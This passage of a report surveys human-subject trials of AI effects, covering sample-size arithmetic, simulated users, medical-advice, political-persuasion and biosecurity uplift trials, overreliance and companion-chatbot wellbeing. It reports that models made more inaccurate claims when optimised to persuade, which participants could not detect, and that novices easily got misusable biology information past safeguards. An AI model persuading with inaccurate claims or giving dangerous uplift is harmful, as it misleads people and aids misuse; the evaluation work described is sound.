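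Participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot, so part of any effect may come from what they expect of AI. A drug trial can use a dummy pill to hide which group each person is in, but a conversation has no equivalent. Researchers can still hide this from whoever scores the results. In the biology trial, participants handed in samples under code names, two couriers with no other role in the evaluation collected them, and the team mixed samples from both groups before assessing them.

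An outcome measure needs a clear threshold and, if possible, some steps below it, because a pass-or-fail measure gives the same result for someone who nearly finished as for someone who never began. The biology team defined success and a lesser milestone for each task, and later recorded 22 smaller steps.

The main analysis usually compares everyone in the groups they were randomly assigned to, including people who dropped out. Analysts often add a second comparison of only those who completed the study as planned. When Hong and colleagues counted everyone, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded in the task of keeping human cells alive, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people with good attendance, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. But people who stay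 for eight weeks may be unusually able or determined, and using AI may affect who stays. The first comparison is therefore safer for judging whether AI caused the difference.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a template for a study's final claim. The claim should name the people and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect and its uncertainty, the comparison, and the period, and then state what would need more evidence. A claim like "AI makes novices more dangerous" leaves out most of these details, which is a good reason to distrust it.

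### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a month with a companion chatbot changes people's scores on a loneliness questionnaire. They express the effect size, d, as the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a difference of 5 points gives d = 0.5. For two equal groups, the number of people needed is:

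n per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

The formula assumes a 5% significance level and 80% power. The significance level is the chance of declaring an effect when none exists, and power is the chance of detecting a true effect of size d. The number 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for that significance level and power.

The study needs 15.7 ÷ 0.25, or about 63 people per group, to detect an effect of d = 0.5, and 15.7 ÷ 0.01, or 1,570 per group, for d = 0.1. An effect one-fifth as large therefore requires 25 times as many participants. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, because false alarms set bad precedents in a young field. This raises the numerator from 15.7 to about 26.6, and the number of people per group to 107 for d = 0.5 and 2,662 for d = 0.1.

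Many existing studies are too small to detect subtle effects. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size, split into two groups of 55, can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.53 or more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological and similar weapons, with sample sizes from 8 to 153.

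A study can also have too few participants because its planners underestimate how hard the task is. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, which justified about 75 people per group. Only 9 of the 153 participants completed them. With a success rate of 6.6% in the internet group, detecting a doubling would have required about 320 people per group at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Finding no significant difference in such a trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference.

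Given these difficulties, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which piloted a laboratory protocol on volunteers, argued that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do rather than seek statistical power. Its reason was that regulators do not currently need a yes or no from such studies. Close observation of ten people can reveal how a chatbot helps or misleads, but it cannot establish how often, which matters because companies use such studies when they decide on releases. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, more practically recommends that reports of small studies state what the studies lack the power to show.

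### Why trials miss rare harms

When the outcome either happens or does not, the calculation uses the proportion of people affected in each group, p₁ and p₂:

n per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

If a crisis affects 0.1% of people without a chatbot and 0.2% of people with one, the expression in square brackets is 0.000999 + 0.001996, or 0.002995, and the squared difference is 0.000001. The study therefore needs about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in all, even though the chatbot doubles the risk.

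If using a chatbot raised the share of people who have a crisis from 0.1% to 0.2%, a trial with 1,000 people per group would on average see one case in the control group and two in the chatbot group. No statistical method could distinguish that difference from chance. Even zero cases among 1,000 users would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Yet among 100 million users, the same increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 100,000 more people in crisis.

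When a harm is rare, researchers can measure a more common event that tends to precede it, such as putting off a visit to the doctor, or they can recruit people at higher risk. But the earlier event may predict the harm poorly, and recruiting people at higher risk creates ethical problems. Researchers usually need records of real use to study the harm itself.

### What else can go wrong

**Dropout and refusal.** Random assignment keeps a comparison fair only if both groups stay intact. If people who find a chatbot upsetting leave the study, the results will make it look less harmful than it is. The biology trial lost 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet group. The similar numbers are reassuring, but they don't prove that the same kinds of people left each group.

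People can also opt out before a study begins. METR started a new trial of AI coding tools in August 2025 and found that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR judged the data unreliable and thought its estimate of the time saved was probably too low. According to a blog post by Dubach, 30–50% of the developers also held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. As people come to depend on these tools, a control group without them will become harder to recruit and less representative.

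Members of the control group can break the rules by opening a chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial cannot easily obtain the experimental drug. If a fifth of the control group does this and gets the full benefit, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth, and the study needs 56% more people to detect it as reliably. To limit this, researchers can supply restricted laptops, monitor use, or seat the groups apart. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested letting participants admit at the end, without penalty, that they broke the rules, so that researchers could exclude their data. A bonus for success makes people try as hard as they would in real life, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

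**Paid online samples.** Recruitment websites can supply hundreds of participants within days, but these participants are paid to finish the task. Someone paid a small sum to play a worried patient has less reason to question a chatbot than someone in pain, and some participants may use their own AI tool to do the task. Recruitment websites also have poor coverage of some countries. Results from these samples are best read as evidence of how people first react to low-stakes tasks.

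Novelty can distort results, because people may explore a new tool with unusual enthusiasm, or use it clumsily at first and then improve. In the biology trial, the AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. A one-hour study would have missed both changes.

Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm. If a chatbot has no effect, one test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but a team that tests 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of at least one. To limit this risk, the team can name a single primary outcome in advance or divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here would lower it from 5% to 0.25%. The stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect, so a harm study that uses it needs more participants when its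 questionnaire measures more outcomes.

A company can change a model during a study without telling anyone. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while its name stayed the same. If the change reaches all participants at the same time, the study still measures a real effect, but it is the effect of a product that changed during the study. If the change reaches some participants before others, the AI group has received two different treatments.

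Researchers usually keep the same model version throughout a study, which requires the provider's cooperation. Hong and colleagues instead gave their AI group each new model as it came out, including GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. This matched how people really use AI, but the result cannot be attributed to any single model.

Publication takes longer still. The biology results appeared six months after the last session, and by then the companies had newer models. Testing those would have required recruiting new participants. Sometimes the old model is no longer available even for comparison. One team planning a study of AI agents had to rule out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Anthropic had retired it.

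### Protecting the participants

A study of harm may cause some of the harm it measures. Participants may read abusive or sexual text, come away believing something false, grow attached to a chatbot that vanishes when the study ends, or learn something dangerous. Universities and most medical funders therefore require an ethics committee to approve the plan first. (Company review committees are a separate matter, and come up in the section on who runs these evaluations.)

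The safest way to protect participants is to design the study so that answers have no real consequences. Bean and colleagues had participants assess invented patients, so a bad answer from the chatbot could not leave anyone with an untreated haemorrhage. Similarly, a study of whether an assistant can talk people into an unsuitable investment can use play money. These designs are less realistic, because people may take more care with their own bodies and savings.

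Consent requires that people know what they may encounter and can leave freely. Hong and colleagues told participants that they would still be paid for the time they had spent if they withdrew. They also paid a bonus for completing the protocol, which helps prevent dropout but puts some pressure on people who want to stop. Full disclosure can spoil a study, because participants who hear that a chatbot will try to mislead them will be more guarded than ordinary users. Ethics committees sometimes let researchers withhold such a detail if the risk is low and participants learn the truth afterwards.

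Screening can keep out people who are especially likely to be harmed. A study of companion chatbots might use a short questionnaire to exclude anyone with recent suicidal thoughts and give them the number of a crisis line. But these may be the people the product endangers, and a trial without them can make it look safer than it is. Researchers should not claim that the system is safe for a group they excluded.

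A stopping rule states in advance when researchers will withdraw a participant or end the trial. In the companion study, a clinician might contact anyone whose depression score rose by a set amount, and an independent board might halt the trial if serious events became more common in the chatbot group. The board needs a stricter statistical threshold when it checks the data before the trial ends, because checking five times at the ordinary 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

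The study ends with a debriefing, in which researchers explain its purpose, reveal any deception and correct false information. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that AI researchers borrow these practices, along with participant training and active requests for feedback, from fields with more experience. A correction does not always work, since people can remember a false claim better than its retraction. In longer studies, researchers can follow up some weeks later to check whether the correction lasted.

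People outside the study may need protection too. The biology trial gave participants models without the usual safety filters, and its published methods might interest someone with bad intentions. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed that risk and authorised publication.

### Simulated users as a substitute

Because of the cost and risks, researchers have tried replacing participants with language models that play the user. A simulated user never drops out, can repeat a conversation many times and cannot be harmed. Ibrahim and colleagues find simulation especially promising where exposing real people would be hard to justify, such as in studies of young people's conversations with AI or emotional attachment to it. Simulation also lets researchers steer every conversation along the same path. Some results are encouraging. *Can LLM User-Proxies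 Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) cites work in which models that drew on interviews with real people reproduced some of those people's survey answers and some experimental results.

Simulators have done less well when compared directly with people in conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used a standard test in which an AI agent handles flight bookings and shop returns for a customer, normally played by a language model. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers were too easy to serve because they volunteered details that people left out and rarely lost patience. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite,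 compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

A simulator can also underestimate an agent on some tasks and overestimate it on others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran 18 of the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent had failed the hardest tasks every time with simulated users, but it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with Americans. On tasks of moderate difficulty, its success rate fell from 60% to 39%. Part of this may be chance, because the researchers used the same few simulated runs both to sort the tasks by difficulty and to compare with people. Across all levels of difficulty, the average gap between simulated and real success was 15.1 percentage points for American users. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African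 American Vernacular English, so a developer who relied on simulation would have the least accurate results for the users whom the agent served worst.

Those studies concern whether an agent completes a task. Wang and Hu tested whether people rely on an answer they have not checked, which is closer to a harm. In the original human experiment, participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose either to use it or to look the answer up themselves. On college mathematics, people relied on the AI 90.1% of the time when it sounded confident and 14.6% of the time when it sounded unsure. One small model playing the user relied on it 94.8% of the time when it sounded confident and 83.3% when it sounded unsure, and another almost never relied on it. The best simulator, a larger model, missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average.

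The same model's estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points on average. Wang and Hu calculated that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points, and that assuming no difference between subjects would give 4.6. Accurate estimates of these differences could have made the simulator useful despite its wrong overall rate, because they would show which conditions increase reliance. All the simulators were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, well behind the best systems of late 2026, and the human data came from only 50 people. Better models may not be enough to solve the problem, because Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

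Simulated users are still useful before people take part. One practitioner in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested running them through a trial first to find confusing instructions and tasks that someone could complete by a trick. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. This works for shop returns, but it is much harder for a teenager's attachment to a chatbot, where the ethical case for simulation is strongest while researchers have the least human data to check it against.

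## What short experiments have found

A short experiment covers one sitting or one bounded task and measures how using an AI system affects someone's decisions, opinions or work soon afterward. Researchers have run such experiments on medical advice, political persuasion, laboratory skills and overreliance. In several cases they also tested the models alone, so the results can show whether a model's score predicts what happens when a person uses it.

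### Medical advice

Bean and colleagues asked whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a symptom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 participants each judged one or two scenarios. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Each group produced 600 answers.

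The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios, with no participant involved:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right level of care about as often as the control group did, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The control group was better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition,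 that would mean about 47% of the control group did.

In the transcripts, people often left out symptoms that the model needed. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

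The second loss came after the model replied. A relevant condition came up in at least 65% of conversations, but participants put one in their final answer only about half as often. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of those suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were right, so participants did little better than they would have by picking from the model's suggestions at random.

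The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and found the scores largely uncorrelated with participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

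Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances of a match. The question about level of care avoided this problem because each answer was a single choice from five options. The gap was smaller on that question, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

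The participants were also healthy enough to treat the exercise as a puzzle, and they received £2.25 for it. Much better models have since replaced the three they used. A newer model that prompted its users for details, as a doctor does, might recover much of the missing information. The trial does not estimate how well people do with such a model, but a developer who wants to claim that they do well would need to test it with people.

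### Political persuasion

A user's lack of skill with chatbots is less of an obstacle in a persuasion experiment than when a patient needs useful help from one, because the model produces the arguments and the participant is the person being persuaded.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had instructed the models to argue for a position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

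The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions to see what made it more persuasive:

| Change | Additional shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.50 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict changes of mind (open models) | 2.32 |
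| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75) |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Tailoring the arguments to the participant | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

The number of factual claims a model made in a conversation mattered more to its persuasiveness than whether it tailored its arguments to each voter. Tailoring made the least difference, though many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. When instructed to use facts, the later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

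The extra claims were less reliable. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with professional fact-checkers' ratings. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But for the later GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions called for facts. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

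This does not mean that lying persuades people. A Llama model told to use made-up information made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims look more like a by-product of making so many claims. Still, several of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The researchers measured changes of opinion against a control group that chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

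AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary crowdworkers did (95% interval 6.7 to 9.7) and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did (3.1 to 6.1). The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Among people who at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

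To close the gap, the researchers first let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. They then limited the AI's messages to about 50 words, compared with almost 300 before, and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). Because the researchers changed message length and reply speed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. But the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, which fits the earlier finding about facts.

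Participants were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

One of the four experiments involved real money. Participants exchanged messages with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. However, the sums were small, and canvassers who are used to speaking to people may be less persuasive when they have to type.

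These effects shrink over time. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave participants a new chance to donate.

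A lasting shift of two points from one short conversation could still matter in a close election if millions of people had such conversations, but the experiments do not show that they would. Participants were paid to take part and spent a median of 14 minutes discussing politics with a stranger or a machine, whereas a voter at home can end the conversation at any time.

Changing someone's mind is also not a harm in itself, since a person may change their view on housing policy because they heard accurate evidence. The stronger evidence of harm is that the methods that made models persuasive often made them less accurate, and that people could not tell.

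### Help with dangerous laboratory work

The trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks but tested only one bounded project. Novices in a laboratory attempted tasks modelled on building a virus, using either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Most participants succeeded at one of the three central tasks, keeping human cells alive, but only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed all three.

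The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

With four successes among 77 people, a true success rate much above 13% is unlikely. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 people with strong records in forecasting contests, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were for 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. The mid-2025 models clearly did not enable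 a quarter of novices to complete the work in eight weeks.

Other measures point to a modest benefit. The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps. But the team turned to the pooled analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned ones, so the pooled estimate is better treated as a reason to run another trial than as a finding.

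The laboratory setting could have biased the result in either direction. Participants had easier work than someone acting alone would, because they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. But they may have used AI poorly. Four in ten never showed a model an image, although images might have helped it diagnose problems. People who used AI more were no more successful in the one task where the researchers could test this, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

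One explanation for the low success rate is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skills that text cannot convey. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another explanation when they reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND.

They concentrated on a planning step that participants could complete entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got it right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a workable plan, partly because the models gave bad advice. Twelve people eventually completed that task. That is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so hands-on work may have been less of a barrier than it first appeared. The 41% is an upper estimate, since the people with bad plans might have failed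 at the bench even with good ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and give better advice in response to badly written questions. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. Until then, the trial by Hong and colleagues remains useful evidence about mid-2025 models and novices, but poor evidence about the risk from today's systems. In a METR post (2026), one of the trial's authors notes that companies launched four new frontier models during it.

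A second experiment used models from about the same period but took place entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of questions and exercises relevant to biosecurity. Ten of the novices had no scientific background, and the rest had studied science or engineering and could program. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those in the AI condition could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

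Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert results. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

The design was weaker than that of the laboratory trial. The ten people without a scientific background alternated between conditions in a fixed rather than random order, and a few participants found questions from two of the public sets online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have put them at a disadvantage. But these flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect of this size.

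The two experiments differed in their participants, tasks and measures, and the reanalysis found that much of the trouble in the laboratory began with a decision made on a screen. This makes it hard to conclude that AI helps with thinking but not with laboratory work. A cleaner comparison would give the same novices a written version of a laboratory task and then the task itself, and record where each person went wrong.

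### Overreliance and its remedies

In both the medical and the biology trial, people sometimes acted on bad advice. Developers have tried to prevent this by changing how answers are presented, such as by adding a warning, an explanation, links to sources or an admission of doubt.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment on several of these features. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional AI model. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, so they could control which answers were right and what accompanied them.

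Explanations made people rely more on Theta both when it was right and when it was wrong. Sources also increased reliance on correct answers, though by less, and they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. If a model learned to write more coherent explanations without becoming more accurate, users would lose one of the few signs that help them catch its errors.

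The evidence on warnings is mixed. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in medical education in which these warnings failed. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and cites evidence that simple disclaimers can work if they stay on the screen. According to the same review, marking the uncertain words in an answer or withholding the direct answer also reduces overreliance. But these methods often slow people down and do not reliably help them accept good answers while rejecting bad ones.

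The distinction matters because a warning can reduce overreliance and still leave people worse off. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users accept 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and answer the rest themselves with 40% accuracy. They end up with 72 correct answers from the model and 4 of their own, or 76 in total. Then a warning makes them equally suspicious of every answer, so they accept only 70%. They accept 14 wrong answers instead of 18, which an evaluator could report as a fall in overreliance. But their total falls to 68 correct answers, 56 from the model and 12 of their own.

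These numbers are invented, but they show that a useful remedy has to make people more suspicious of wrong answers than of correct ones. Expressing doubt can do this only if the model tends to sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong. In the human experiment that Wang and Hu used to test simulated users, participants relied on the AI far more often when it sounded confident. If a model sounds confident about its mistakes, this tendency leads people to rely on wrong answers.

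Users trained in AI can still be misled by a model's errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and those in the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

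### What a model's own score predicts

Testing models alone has mostly overestimated how much AI helps people. The size of the error depended on what people still had to do themselves. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants answered the same kinds of questions that researchers use to test models, and could copy a model's answer if they trusted it. AI helped them greatly, although the models alone often did even better. Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe, and they got no measurable benefit. In the biology laboratory experiment, people also had to carry out the advice over several weeks. By then, according to METR, o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

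A test of the model alone may also rank models in the wrong order. In the medical trial, Command R+ was the least likely of the three models to name a relevant condition when tested alone and the most likely to mention one in conversation, although the differences in conversation were within the margin of error. *ChatBench* similarly found that a model's own accuracy on a question was only loosely related to its users' accuracy on the same question.

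Persuasion tests that show people a single message can err in the opposite direction, by underestimating the model. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message from it. General capability was also a poor guide to persuasiveness. Among models that companies had already refined for release, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is thought to be considerably larger.

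However, the number of checkable claims in a text did predict persuasion well. In the 2026 experiments, the average number per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. A developer could count claims in a new model's output without recruiting anyone, which is the kind of inexpensive test that Ibrahim and colleagues hope experiments with people will make possible. The test would need regular checking, because the 89% describes group averages and not individual conversations, and in the more varied 2025 experiments the number of claims explained only 44% of the differences between conditions. A model that learned to pad its messages with trivial facts might also score highly without persuading anybody.

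The METR post argues that developers can no longer rule out biological risks with static tests alone, because models now beat experts on most of these tests. A trial with people can fill part of the gap, but its result depends on the participants' skill with the model and the tools they have, as well as on the model. The danger from a released model may therefore grow as people get better at using it, even if the model never changes.

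## Studies that follow users for weeks

A single session can show whether someone enjoys talking to a chatbot, but not whether they come to depend on it. Dependence appears later, when the chatbot is unavailable or when people keep returning although they enjoy it less. Because people differ so much in how lonely they are to begin with, researchers need to question the same person before and after a period of use. To measure loss of skill, they also have to take the tool away and see what the person can still do.

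Two experiments tested whether students retain what they gain from using AI, and their results differed. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), one group used ChatGPT and the other used Google with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group performed better but retained less. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 211 undergraduates attended two sessions about a week apart. Those with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test (the control group averaged 56.3%) and kept a smaller advantage after losing access. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, which may help people learn in a way that getting finished code does not. Both experiments involved people who were still learning. Establishing whether experienced workers lose skills they already have would take months or years.

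### Starting and stopping

Most long studies assign people to use a system regularly for several weeks. Researchers choose the system and can vary one feature, such as its voice or warmth. The comparison group uses another version, does a different activity or carries on as usual. But participants talk to the chatbot because a study pays them to, and a few assigned minutes a day may have little in common with the hours an attached user spends by choice.

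The alternative is deactivation, in which researchers randomly assign some existing users to stop using a product for a time. Economists had already used this design to study Facebook when *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to AI assistants. Deactivation measures how an established habit affects people's lives, and researchers can still use it when almost everyone has already used AI. But participants lose the whole product at once, so researchers cannot tell which feature mattered. They also learn only about people who were willing to stop.

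The effects of starting to use a chatbot may not be the reverse of the effects of stopping. A person told to chat for five minutes a day takes on a small task, while a person who stops after two years has to find other ways to get things done and may turn to people for help. If using the chatbot has already ended a friendship, two weeks without it may not restore that friendship.

### Four weeks of assigned conversations

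On 21 March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab announced two parallel studies in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025). One was a randomised trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The other analysed how ChatGPT's ordinary users behaved.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, gave them ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use these for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. Some people typed, some talked to a neutral, professional voice, and others to a more expressive, engaging one. Their daily conversation was about anything they liked, a set personal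 topic such as what they felt grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as how historical events shaped technology.

Questionnaires covered loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences. Participants first answered the questions about dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the baseline included any attachment that had already formed.

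With time spent on the chatbot held constant, people in both voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and they showed less problematic use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but also less dependent. The regression coefficients for these differences were small, between 0.03 and 0.11 in absolute value.

Random assignment only partly protects these experimental results from bias, because participants chose how long to chat and the form of the chatbot influenced that choice. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who used the chatbot for six minutes a day was therefore an unusually keen user in the text group but a typical one in the engaging-voice group, so comparing the groups at equal usage time compares different kinds of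 people. It would be safer to compare everyone in each assigned group, regardless of how long they chatted.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample over the month. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, a holiday or the change of season could explain both declines.

The most worrying result is that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to chat for longer. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28.

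*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) examined this pattern more closely. Time spent chatting had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in socialising, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation. But people who socialised less at the start also later used the chatbot slightly more, and a break-up in the second week could increase both isolation and use.

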